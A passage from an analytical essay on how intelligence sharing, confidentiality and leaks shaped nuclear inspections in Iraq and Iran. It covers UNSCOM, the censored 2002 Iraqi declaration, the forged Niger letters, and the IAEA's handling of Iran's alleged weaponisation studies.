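The count of suspected facilities is also weak because it leaves out any plant that nobody suspects. Clawson, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, notes that before 1990 Iraq concealed activities from foreign intelligence agencies as well as from the IAEA. The number of suspected plants could fall because fewer exist or because governments have become better at hiding them.

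Syria also shows that protecting information well may not be enough to get states to share intelligence promptly. Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. In April 2008, after the reactor was gone, the United States gave the IAEA its evidence that the building had been one. The IAEA had already had a confidentiality regime for more than ten years. Fear of a leak may have contributed to the delay, but a government that expects its ally to destroy a reactor has other reasons not to send inspectors there first.

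### When exposing a violation does harm

In their 2018 article, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a violation can weaken the rules as well as strengthen them, so harm to intelligence sources is not the only risk. If states learn that many others are cheating, they may conclude that cheating carries little disgrace, which the article calls the pessimism mechanism. If a state learns that a neighbour is building a bomb, it may want one for its own defence, which the article calls the threat mechanism.

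They set this out in a mathematical model with three states. State A may secretly break the rules. State B would like to know whether A has done so. An enforcer, which in their cases is the United States, can see what A has done and decides whether to reveal it. A simplified form of B's decision is that B will arm if

b + q × d > Ω

Here b is what B gains from having the bomb, d is the extra security B gets from matching a neighbour that already has one, and q is B's estimate of the probability that A has broken the rules. Ω is the value B places on each state's compliance, including its own.

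Suppose b is 2, d is 6 and Ω is 5. If B is sure that A is innocent, the left side is 2 and B obeys the rules. If B is sure that A has cheated, the left side is 8 and B arms. The tipping point is a 50 percent probability that A has cheated.

The enforcer should expose A's programme if pressure would make A give it up, because B would then have nothing to fear. It should also expose the programme if B would obey the rules anyway. But if A would not give way and B would respond by arming, exposure would lead to a second violation, so the enforcer does better to say nothing and keep B's suspicion below 50 percent.

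Carnegie and Carson checked this against thirteen cases, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately, and relied heavily on declassified American documents. They found that the United States had concealed what it knew in five cases, those of Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990. In each case, American officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that other states would follow. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." In the other eight cases, at least one of the two conditions was missing and the United States disclosed what it knew.

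All thirteen results match the prediction, but "publicity" here includes private warnings to other governments as well as public statements and authorised leaks. When the United States discovered South Korea's programme in the 1970s, it quietly approached possible suppliers and let officials talk to reporters, but avoided openly criticising an ally. So a programme could count as publicised even if ordinary citizens heard very little about it.

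American motives are also hard to separate. Carnegie and Carson reject the idea that the United States simply protected its friends, because India and Iraq were not allies. They accept that it had several reasons to hide Pakistan's programme, including that exposing it would have triggered sanctions by Congress. Their evidence on Iraq is weaker than it looks, because most of the documents they quote on the danger that other states would copy Iraq date from 1979, several years before the period of concealment. In the 1980s the United States also wanted trade and better relations with Baghdad, which alone might explain its silence.

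Concealment also does long-term harm in the model, because states that know the enforcer sometimes hides violations are less reassured by its silence. In the example above, B's suspicion could pass 50 percent, leading B to arm even though A had done nothing. The enforcer can't solve this by promising to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to break the promise when it finds a violation it cannot reverse. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less freedom to conceal could help. They think America's silence about Iraq may be part of why states strengthened the IAEA after 1991.

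Their argument might persuade an official to keep a secret for a few years, but it is a poor reason to leave the decision to officials alone. American law made aid to Pakistan depend on certification that it had no nuclear device, and the Reagan administration went on certifying this long after the United States knew it was false. The secrecy may have helped to restrain other countries, but it also kept legislators from applying their own law, and they could not judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile because they did not know about it.

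### Choosing what inspectors see

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments still decide which violations to report, even to an organisation that can keep secrets, and that they will normally protect themselves and their friends. In the book they compare this discretion to a spigot that informed states can turn on and off. The states with the best intelligence can therefore influence which countries the inspectors investigate, without bribing or threatening anyone.

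Suppose a rival and an ally of the United States each have a secret enrichment plant, and the United States knows about both. It tells the IAEA only about the rival's plant. The inspectors examine the tip fairly, confirm it and report the rival to the Board. Every statement in their report is true, but the overall picture is badly distorted, and nobody in Vienna can correct it because nobody there knows about the ally's plant.

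Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation's reputation depends on whether it fairly analyses the information it receives, not on whether that information is balanced. They add that outsiders usually don't know who submitted what, so selective sharing may do its reputation little damage. That prediction may well be right, but it is rather worrying for accountability, because the organisation could keep its good name for reasons unrelated to whether it deserves it. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a wider problem of this kind, writing that confidentiality increases the risk of corruption and the appearance of unaccountable judgements.

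Some remedies would not expose any source. For example, the IAEA could publish how many governments gave it intelligence each year, or how often it rejected what they offered. These figures would show whether it depended on one or two governments, but not what those governments had held back.

### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The 1991 ceasefire terms made the IAEA responsible for inspecting Iraq for nuclear weapons, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, responsible for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few resources of its own and borrowed inspectors, equipment and intelligence from governments, above all the United States.

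UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq moved documents and equipment to keep them from the inspectors. From the mid-1990s, it listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how Iraq was doing this. The security services that hid weapons material also protected Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted conversation that could help inspectors find a hidden document could also help the United States locate him.

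In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March the Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to spy on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. American officials maintained that their intelligence work had supported the inspections. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years. The accusation was partly true, although Iraq also used it as an excuse for obstruction, and many people had dismissed it as only that.

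By the time the reports appeared, Iraq had stopped cooperating in 1998 and the inspectors had left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. The reports damaged UNSCOM's chance of returning, because it could hardly ask Iraq, or Iraq's supporters on the Security Council, to trust its neutrality. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were to be UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

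UNSCOM had achieved a lot in the meantime. Rolf Ekeus, who led it until 1997, later told a meeting summarised by the Carnegie Moscow Center that Iraq had made no significant progress on its banned programmes while UNSCOM was monitoring it. He also stressed inspectors' need for good intelligence. Ekeus was not a neutral judge of his own organisation, but one government's abuse of the arrangement does not invalidate the case for using intelligence.

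Acton (2014) similarly argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a country and check. He therefore considers sharing intelligence critical to verifying arms control agreements. However, an agency may lose a source if an inspector is careless, and sharing may damage the inspectorate's reputation for neutrality, which is the main reason a suspicious government lets it in.

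Carnegie and Carson's theory is mostly about whether an organisation can keep a government's secrets from the country under inspection. UNSCOM had the opposite failure, in which information about the inspected country reached a government that wanted to overthrow its leader. Strong safes and loyal staff do not prevent this if the government that supplies the equipment also collects the information.

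The IAEA's secrecy clauses address part of the problem, since the IAEA can accept intelligence but is not supposed to share inspection results in return. But the clauses could not have stopped a foreign agency from hiding a device in IAEA equipment without the IAEA's knowledge. Preventing that requires independent technicians who can examine everything a government donates.

Accountability had failed as well. The Security Council had created UNSCOM and received its reports, but those reports could not have disclosed an operation that UNSCOM did not know about. Officials revealed the details to journalists, and by then no inspectors were left in Iraq. UNMOVIC did not begin inspections there until November 2002.

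## Iraq, 2002 and 2003: a censored declaration and a public correction

The Security Council resolution that sent the inspectors back gave Iraq until 8 December 2002 to account fully for its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq delivered a declaration of 11,807 pages a day early. Iraq denied having any banned weapons, while the American and British governments insisted it had them. The Council's 15 members were supposed to judge who was right, but ten of them received only a censored version of the declaration.

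### Who read the whole declaration

The IAEA in Vienna took the nuclear volumes, about 2,100 pages. The plan for handling the Council's copy had changed by the time it reached New York on the evening of Sunday 8 December.

Two days earlier, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, had warned the Council that the declaration might contain sensitive information. According to Giraldo's *Letter dated 20 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Colombia* (2003), the Council agreed that UNMOVIC would keep its copy, and that UNMOVIC and the IAEA would separate out the sensitive material before any of the 15 members saw anything. On the Sunday, however, the Council's president, Alfonso Valdivieso of Colombia, gave immediate access to members with "the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation" (United Nations, *Press Statement on Iraq by Security Council President*, 2002), meaning the five permanent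 members. American diplomats sent the Council's copy to Washington the next morning, and officials there made duplicates for Britain, France, Russia and China.

Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, decided late on the Friday that they did not want to wait seven to ten days for the screening. Powell telephoned Colombian officials over the weekend. He had just visited Colombia, where he announced major increases in American military aid. A Colombian diplomat told Preston that the government had made a "political decision" to go along. That doesn't prove that Colombia agreed because of the aid, but Giraldo left the calls out of his assessment for the UN, and wrote only that the Security Council president had acted at the request of some members after consulting all of them.

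Syria formally dissociated itself from the decision. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said he had no problem with it, but two days later called the American handling of the document "unfortunate", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002).

The legal argument for favouring the five permanent members came from the NPT, which recognises them as nuclear powers. The ten elected members had all joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so the treaty restricted their access to weapons data. An American official told Preston that the five had nothing to gain from an uncensored text because they already knew how nuclear weapons work.

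This is a good argument about bomb designs, but it doesn't cover the rest of the declaration. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons give the permanent members no special right to know how to produce anthrax or nerve gas. They could claim only greater expertise on the chapters about these weapons, and a country such as Norway might reasonably have disputed that claim.

Hardly anyone thought the whole text should be public. Iraq's foreign minister had warned in his covering letter that publishing the technical parts would be risky. ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, at first resisted pressure from several Council members, including the United States, to hand over the nuclear volumes. A UN official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* that ElBaradei feared a leak.

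### What the inspectors cut

UNMOVIC edited the chemical and biological parts of the declaration and the IAEA edited the nuclear part, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). This contradicts a claim that soon spread, for example in Democracy Now!'s *Top Secret Iraq Weapons Report Says the U.S. Government & Corporations Helped* (2002), that the United States had censored the elected members' copies itself.

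But the permanent members, who could read the whole declaration, did advise on what to cut from the version given to the other ten members. On 10 December Blix told reporters that he had asked the permanent members to advise him by that Friday on what was sensitive, and that the declaration did contain some "cookbooks" for proliferation (transcript in Scoop, *Initial analysis of Iraqi declaration next week*, 2002).

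The IAEA listed its deletions in a published briefing to the Council, *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*. It had removed information on weapons technology and on turning nuclear material into a weapon, descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop these or the equipment for producing bomb material, and anything that would provide a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a "guide" to where to buy it. The IAEA called its editing minimal, but only someone with both versions could check that claim.

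Some outside evidence suggests that the technical cuts were necessary. The Associated Press saw Iraq's secret 1996 nuclear declaration, which UN officials described as virtually identical to the new one. According to the AP's report, carried by Fox News as *Iraq Used Many Suppliers for Nuke Program*, the 1996 declaration contained diagrams, plans and test results on enrichment, detonation, implosion and warhead construction.

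RFE/RL (2002) reported that the elected members each received about 3,000 of the declaration's 12,000 pages. Blix had said that the "main part" of the document ran to about 3,000 pages and that the working version would cover that part, so much of what was missing was probably supporting material that nobody had time to screen, rather than material the inspectors had censored. Elected members still had no way to look up the evidence behind a statement.

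Some of those members had had the edited text for only one day when the Council discussed the declaration on 19 December. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, admitted that his analysts had spent the previous week preparing that version, so his comments on the substance were provisional. He could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statement that it had no banned weapons. Britain's ambassador said there was "no doubt" that the declaration had omissions. Syria's ambassador attended but did not take part because he could not evaluate a text he had not fully seen, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002).

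Despite the secrecy, the United States could not describe the declaration however it liked, because France and Russia, which were much less willing to go to war, also had the full text. But countries such as Mexico and Cameroon, which had votes on the Security Council, had to rely on the inspectors or one of the five permanent members to know what the full text said.

Outsiders could learn that Iraq had largely resubmitted old material without seeing any sensitive pages. American officials had released the table of contents, and the Associated Press compared it line by line with the one from 1996 and found that the differences were mostly in translation. The IAEA also said publicly that the account of the programme before 1991 contained no substantive changes from the version Iraq had submitted in 1998. The resubmission was consistent with both Iraq's claim that it had done nothing since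 and the suspicion that it was hiding something.

### The names of the suppliers

Blix also intended to withhold the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes, mainly because inspectors needed those companies as informants. In the 1990s UNSCOM had often asked suppliers what they had sold and to whom, and had found front companies by comparing the answers. Its head, Rolf Ekeus, kept their names secret so that the suppliers would keep cooperating. Blix also pointed out that some companies had exported legally without knowing where their goods would end up. His spokesman gave the example of a firm that thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewery.

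Governments also had less respectable reasons for withholding the companies' names. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, Council members worried that the names would embarrass their countries' companies, and that Iraq had included prestigious firms for that purpose. Dawn reported that arms experts thought companies from all five permanent members had probably sold Iraq materials used in its weapons programmes. If so, the five governments that advised on the editing had a stake in whether the companies were named.

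The names began to come out anyway on 17 December, when the Berlin newspaper die tageszeitung started publishing articles based on several hundred pages of the uncut text obtained by its Geneva correspondent, Andreas Zumach. Iraq had listed about 150 foreign companies, more than half of them German, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. Die tageszeitung also counted 24 American companies and reported that four US government departments had helped Iraq. It said one of them, the Department of Energy, had delivered non-nuclear parts for the bomb programme in the 1980s. The most awkward allegation in Germany, recounted in DW's *Iraqi Report Could Prove Damaging to Germany* (2002), was that the authorities had tolerated illegal arms deals and to some extent promoted them.

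These were Iraq's statements, which the inspectors had not endorsed. The Associated Press asked some of the companies named in the 1996 list about their entries. Consarc, a furnace maker in New Jersey, said its furnaces had never reached Iraq, and Motorola could find no record of selling the light detectors attributed to it. Most of the sales had been legal, and governments had often known about them. Between 1985 and 1990 the US Commerce Department licensed the export to Iraq of $1.5 billion worth of technology with possible military uses.

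The nonproliferation reason applies to some of these names. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, told the Los Angeles Times that naming companies and describing their technologies could give other countries "a road map" for buying the same things. That concern is serious for a company that sells something rare, such as centrifuge designs, and much weaker for a maker of optical fibre or trucks. But the most obvious company of the first kind, the German firm H&H Metallform, was already notorious because German courts had convicted two of its employees in 1993. David Albright, another former inspector, thought publicity could even help by discouraging companies from selling to countries where they could not tell how the buyer would use the goods.

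Protecting informants seems a better reason, especially as Tucker said that companies had cooperated with UNSCOM on condition that it did not identify them publicly. Breaking that promise could have deprived the inspectors of a good source of evidence. But UNSCOM made the promise to companies, not governments. Voters can learn a good deal about a ministry from its decision to license an export, and disclosing that decision does not reveal how to build a bomb.

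The inspectors could have published the number of suppliers in each country, the general types of goods and the number of sales that governments had licensed. The Associated Press reported supplier totals for the nuclear programme (more than 30 German, 11 British and 10 American), and these would not help anyone buy a centrifuge.

### The Niger documents

In the same weeks, the United States and Britain used secret evidence to publicly accuse Iraq of having sought uranium from Africa. A British government dossier made the allegation in September 2002, the US State Department named Niger in December, and President Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. Iraq denied the accusation. The IAEA told the Council in December that it would pursue the matter but needed to see the evidence.

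That evidence included letters, supposedly between Iraqi agents and officials in Niger, about a sale of uranium between 1999 and 2001. According to a 2004 US Senate Intelligence Committee inquiry, the United States had held copies since October 2002 and passed them to the IAEA on 4 February 2003. ElBaradei said publicly only that they came from "a number of states". The Washington Post reported at the time that Britain had supplied them, according to Democracy Now!'s *US UK relied on forged document*.

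The IAEA obtained correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the letters, VOA reported. It also discussed the allegation with Iraq and Niger. The work took about a month. On 3 March the IAEA told American diplomats that the letters were forgeries, a conclusion outside experts agreed with. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council, in open session, that they were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations based on them were "unfounded".

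If the United States had handed over the letters in mid-December, the inspectors would have finished their month's work before Bush's speech. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, inspectors test a government's intelligence against their own evidence. That worked well here once the inspectors had the intelligence.

ElBaradei could speak openly partly because he was reporting to the Council under its Iraq resolutions, which, unlike an ordinary safeguards agreement, required public as well as confidential work. He still did not name the states that had supplied the letters or accuse anyone of forging them. He also did not publish the letters, so members of the public could not repeat the comparison, though governments with copies could. None of those governments produced evidence that the letters were genuine.

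His finding covered only the letters, but he added that the IAEA had seen no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, quoted this passage. Britain refused to withdraw its broader claim about Africa, saying it had other intelligence. Jones, a Labour member of parliament, later criticised this refusal in a submission to the official British inquiry into the war.

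### The aluminium tubes

The other main piece of nuclear evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The Bush administration said Iraq could use them to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted to inspectors in November 2002 that it had tried several times to import such tubes, but said they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The IAEA noticed that the nuclear part of the declaration did not mention these attempts, and ElBaradei complained about the lack of detail at a press briefing on 19 December.

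Judging what Iraq had intended to do with the tubes was harder for the inspectors than comparing signatures. By 7 March they had concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The Independent reported this as confirmation that the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges, which was somewhat stronger than ElBaradei's wording. He also told the Council that none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in centrifuges, which also contradicted American claims.

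Together, these findings discredited nearly all of the public case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart it.

### Twelve days before the war

The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, and the war began the next day.

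The correction did not prevent the invasion partly because the nuclear claims were only part of the case for war. A government that wanted to invade could accept everything ElBaradei had said about Niger and still cite Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. By the end of February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, but Blix still could not account for all of Iraq's old stocks of these weapons. For example, Iraq said it had produced 8,500 litres of anthrax, while UNSCOM had calculated that it could have produced about three times as much, and there was too little evidence that Iraq had destroyed it all. On 19 March Blix told the Council that three and a half months of work had not brought the assurances it needed (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

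The correction also came late. The official British investigation, the Iraq Inquiry, found that the US administration had entirely driven the timing of military action, and that Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had accepted the American timetable at the end of January. The IAEA did not yet have the letters. Even if ElBaradei had announced his finding the day they arrived, the two governments would already have largely made their decision.

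Publicity did make the claim harder to defend afterwards. Journalists and legislators could compare what their leaders had told them with a dated finding and a short account of how the IAEA had reached it. In July 2003 the White House conceded that the uranium claim should not have been in the President's speech. If ElBaradei had sent his conclusion only to the governments that supplied the letters, the public would have gone on hearing the accusation without learning that the documents were forged.

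## Iran, 2003 to 2012: secret evidence and leaked reports

ElBaradei rejected the Niger letters in an open session of the Security Council. He reported on Iran mainly to the Board, in restricted documents that people around the world could still read within a day or so.

The investigation began after open sources revealed in 2002 that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. In 2003 and 2004 inspectors confirmed that Iran had used nuclear material for years without declaring it, in experiments that included enriching uranium and separating plutonium. They had more difficulty establishing whether Iran had also been designing a bomb, because most of that evidence came from foreign intelligence agencies.

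### How a restricted report reached the public

The Secretariat sent each report on Iran to every member state, more than 150 governments by 2011. Someone in one of those governments then gave a copy to a news agency or a research group. The report of 8 November 2011 appeared the same afternoon on the website of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington group run by the former inspector David Albright. The New York Times posted a copy a few hours later, according to the blog emptywheel's *Did the US Authorize Albright and Sanger to Publish the IAEA Iran* (2011). David Sanger, who covered the report for the Times, told the blog that the reports "leak immediately" because they have so many recipients.

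Iran had complained about leaked reports since at least September 2005, when it wrote that Western media always released them before the Board met. The leaks have continued, and in June 2026 Reuters quoted a confidential report on the day it went to member states, according to Iran International's *IAEA report urges Iran to cooperate, allow inspections to resume* (2026).

The Board usually made the same reports on Iran public a week or two later. It derestricted the report of 8 November 2011 after ten days and the report of 16 November 2009 after eleven. *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, by McIntosh and Burr, found that the Board decided in 1996 to release most of its other papers after two years, but never published that decision and had released very few of them by 2015. That year, the Board derestricted a report on Iran because a member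 state asked for it during the meeting.

A leak therefore gave the public the text only about ten days sooner, but during that time people who already had it could shape how everyone else understood it. Albright was explaining the 2011 report to journalists before it appeared. Both ISIS and the Times then described the report as "released" by the IAEA, although the agency had not released it.

The reports contained far more detail than the public gets about an ordinary country. In 2011 readers could learn how many centrifuges Iran had installed in each hall at Natanz, and that inspectors at one laboratory had measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had declared. Iran's 2005 letter also asked the IAEA to consider the threat of armed attack on its plants. That threat is a reasonable concern when publishing what particular halls contain, but less so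 when publishing a discrepancy in a laboratory's records.

### The alleged studies

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents that American intelligence had obtained from Iran. It called them the "alleged studies", and they covered three kinds of work:

- The "green salt" project concerned turning uranium oxide into uranium tetrafluoride, a step towards a supply of uranium for a secret enrichment programme.
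- The explosives work included fast detonators and a test that might apply to an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts.
- Project 111 was a redesign of the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to hold a new spherical payload.

Some of this work has other uses. Iran told the IAEA, for example, that it had developed the detonators for civil and conventional military purposes. It therefore mattered whether the three kinds of work belonged to a single programme. In May 2008 the IAEA could not yet show Iran that the uranium project was connected to the missile project, but it later saw documents that it thought established the link.

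*Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009), published by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), gives the most detailed account of where the files came from. Intelligence officials told ISIS that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, who passed the files to his wife shortly before his arrest. She fled to Turkey and gave them to American officials. The officials assumed that he was dead.

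### Answering documents without copies

Iran agreed in August 2007 to a plan for settling the IAEA's remaining questions, and by February 2008 six issues other than the alleged studies were closed or no longer outstanding. Between February and May the Secretariat showed Iran material on the alleged studies. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment, confirming some of the names, places and organisations but calling the documents forged.

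Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, described the procedure to the Board that June, in a speech reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). Over three days, Iranian experts had seen 86 pages as slides and taken notes. They asked for copies because Iran believed the 2007 plan entitled it to them, but the Secretariat told them that the United States had not given permission. Soltanieh said that all but one of the documents had come from the United States, that none of the pages bore a classification mark, and that the few letters did not follow the defence ministry's format. He thought the originals would prove that the documents were forged, and asked whether a government that makes an accusation may also dictate how the IAEA uses the evidence.

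ElBaradei agreed with part of this complaint. He told the same meeting that the IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*). He asked for the release of documents that were not proliferation-sensitive, including those said to show the links between the three kinds of work. In September 2009, he again asked the suppliers to let him share as much as possible.

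His wording suggests that the restriction was partly meant to avoid spreading weapons know-how. This is an odd reason to withhold a document from the country that supposedly wrote it, although copies might travel further, and a forgery could teach Iran something new. Protecting sources is probably a better reason. A complete set of copies would show Iran exactly which files had leaked and in which versions, which could help it work out who had had access to them. This disclosure dilemma would have been less acute for the files in the ISIS account, since Iran had already caught the man who took them, but the IAEA had other material from other governments.

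The restriction made forgery much harder to prove or rule out than it had been with the Niger letters, which the IAEA could compare with genuine correspondence. In this case, any genuine letters were in Iranian files, and Iran had strong reasons to be selective about what it handed over.

The IAEA relied instead on whether the material was consistent. It questioned the supplier about its sources and the forensic tests it had done, and concluded that more than a thousand pages of complex, interconnected technical work were unlikely to be fabricated. This is decent evidence against a crude forgery, but weaker evidence against someone having added a few false pages to a genuine archive. That is also the possibility Iran could best have tested if it had copies.

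The restriction does not excuse all of Iran's behaviour. Iran refused to let inspectors visit workshops where, according to the documents, engineers had made prototype parts. After August 2008, it also stopped engaging with the substance of the allegations. Neither refusal depended on whether Iran had been given the evidence on paper or shown it on a slide.

### The assessment ElBaradei did not publish

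By the summer of 2009, some governments were telling journalists that ElBaradei was withholding evidence. IAEA experts, including a nuclear weapons specialist, had written an internal assessment called *Possible Military Dimensions of Iran's Nuclear Program*, one version of which was 67 pages long. ElBaradei had not sent the assessment to the Board.

ElBaradei called the allegations "politically motivated and totally baseless" in his speech of 7 September, *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2009). He said the Board had received all the relevant information that the Secretariat had critically assessed under its standard practices. He also accused the governments of trying to influence his staff, in breach of Article VII.F of the Statute, which binds the staff to secrecy.

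Ten days later the Associated Press published excerpts from the assessment. The IAEA replied the same day, in *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009), that it had "no concrete proof" of a past or present Iranian weapons programme. On 2 October ISIS posted longer excerpts. A senior European official told the New York Times that the excerpts were authentic but that the text contained "some loose language" and was not ready for publication. The Times report, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2009), suggested that the leaks might have been meant to press ElBaradei into releasing the whole document.

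According to the most alarming sentence in the excerpts, Iran had enough information to design and produce a workable implosion bomb. One newspaper ran the Associated Press story as *Nuke agency says Iran can make bomb*. Elsewhere the experts were more careful. They thought it "possible", based on a 15-page document about shaping uranium metal, that Iran knew what went inside the explosive charge. They also did not believe that Iran could yet fit a nuclear warhead to the Shahab 3 with any confidence that it would work. The news agency IPS pointed out the gap between the headline conclusion and the evidence offered for it.

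ElBaradei's denial was compatible with the existence of the assessment because of how the Secretariat defined what it had to report. Just before the Board met, the IAEA (2009) explained that it included intelligence in reports only after the Secretariat had vetted and corroborated it and the supplier had agreed to share it with Iran. All the relevant staff and the Director General also had to agree to the reports. A staff judgement that ElBaradei doubted could therefore never complete this process, and he could truthfully say that he had withheld nothing that had completed it. A government on the Board could not have known from his denial that it was limited in this way.

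ElBaradei still had good reason to be cautious. He had seen governments go to war over Iraq after making nuclear claims that turned out to be false, and he wrote of the Iranian documents in his memoirs that "No one knew if any of this was real", as quoted by Common Dreams (2014). Some IAEA officials thought the assessment went too far, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Secret Iran nuclear report*. Heinonen, then head of safeguards, had shown governments some of the evidence in February 2008, so ElBaradei was mostly withholding his experts' opinion of it.

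But the Times also reported that he considered confronting Iran counterproductive. If that influenced his decision, he made a diplomatic choice that belonged to the Board. He could have told the Board that his experts had reached a tentative view, that others in the Secretariat disagreed, and why. Instead, the public learned the experts' view from excerpts of a working draft, chosen by people who wanted more pressure on Iran.

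### The annex of November 2011

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. In September 2011 he told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the IAEA's concerns in more detail, so that all member states were fully informed. He did so in the annex to the IAEA's report of 8 November 2011, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2011/65), which the Board published.

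The evidence now went well beyond the alleged studies. More than ten governments had supplied information, including financial records, travel details and procurement data. The IAEA had added satellite images, scientific papers and interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. It judged the information "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some relevant activities had continued afterwards and might still be going on.

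The IAEA could check only part of what governments told it about the Parchin military base. They said Iran had installed a large chamber there in 2000 for testing explosives, and commercial satellite images were consistent with this. The IAEA used independent evidence, including a paper by a foreign expert who had worked in Iran, to confirm the chamber's dimensions and that its design could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, but had not gone to the area where the IAEA now believed the chamber was. The IAEA therefore had much stronger evidence that the chamber existed than of what Iran had done in it.

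The foreign expert had ostensibly gone to Iran to help make tiny industrial diamonds, which also involves explosives. The IAEA mentioned this in the annex, but emptywheel found no reference to the diamonds in the first stories by Reuters, the BBC, the Washington Post or the New York Times. Anyone who doubted the coverage could find the innocent explanation in the full text, but could not have done so with only a few leaked excerpts.

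Readers still could not judge the sources. The IAEA repeatedly attributed claims to "a Member State" without naming it. Allied governments share intelligence, so information from more than ten of them could have come from far fewer original sources. The IAEA called its sources independent, but only people with access to the files could check that. It also acknowledged that it understood Iran's activities after 2003 less well than the earlier ones.

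Critics accused Amano of taking sides. An opinion article published by PBS (2011) contrasted the annex with ElBaradei's measured reports and argued that the IAEA had become a political instrument of the United States and its allies. Russia also protested. Robert Kelley, a former inspector who had reviewed the original data in 2005, called the annex "old news". If Kelley was right, the annex contained little that was new to intelligence agencies, but it was the most detailed account of the case that the public had seen from the organisation responsible for judging it.

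Hibbs called Amano's decision a calculated risk. He wrote that Amano had judged the intelligence authentic, which is slightly stronger than the annex's wording, "overall, credible". Under that wording, some of the items could be false.

Amano's decision to publish was probably the better one for public accountability. Iran had not discussed the allegations seriously for three years, so waiting for it to cooperate could have meant waiting indefinitely, and more leaks were likely in the meantime. Publishing the complete argument also let Iran, Russia and outside scientists challenge specific claims. The main objection is that this was unfair to Iran, because the IAEA's detailed accusation was based partly on documents Iran had not been allowed copies of. The governments that supplied the documents could have removed much of that objection by letting the IAEA give Iran copies, as ElBaradei had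 asked in 2008.

### The graph of November 2012

On 27 November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph that it said suggested Iran was working on a bomb. Officials from "a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had supplied it, on condition that the AP not name them or their country. They wanted to strengthen the argument that Iran's programme had to be stopped. According to Hibbs, people in Vienna speculated that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to prevent a negotiated settlement.

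The graph showed the power and energy of a nuclear explosion over a few millionths of a second, with a total yield of about 50 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Two physicists, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012), soon pointed out a "massive error". Power is the rate at which a bomb releases energy, so the area under the power curve should equal the total yield. But the axis gave power in kilotons per second, and on that scale the area was nearly 2 million kilotons, far more than the 57,000 kilotons of the largest bomb ever tested.

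Albright noticed that the figures worked if the axis was really in joules per 10 nanoseconds. A kiloton is about 4.18 × 10¹² joules, so

1 joule per 10 nanoseconds = 10⁸ joules per second ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ kilotons per second

and the total becomes

2,000,000 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 48 kilotons

which is close to the yield on the graph. Such a close match is unlikely to be an accident. It suggests that somebody had started from a proper calculation, or copied one, and then put the wrong label on the axis.

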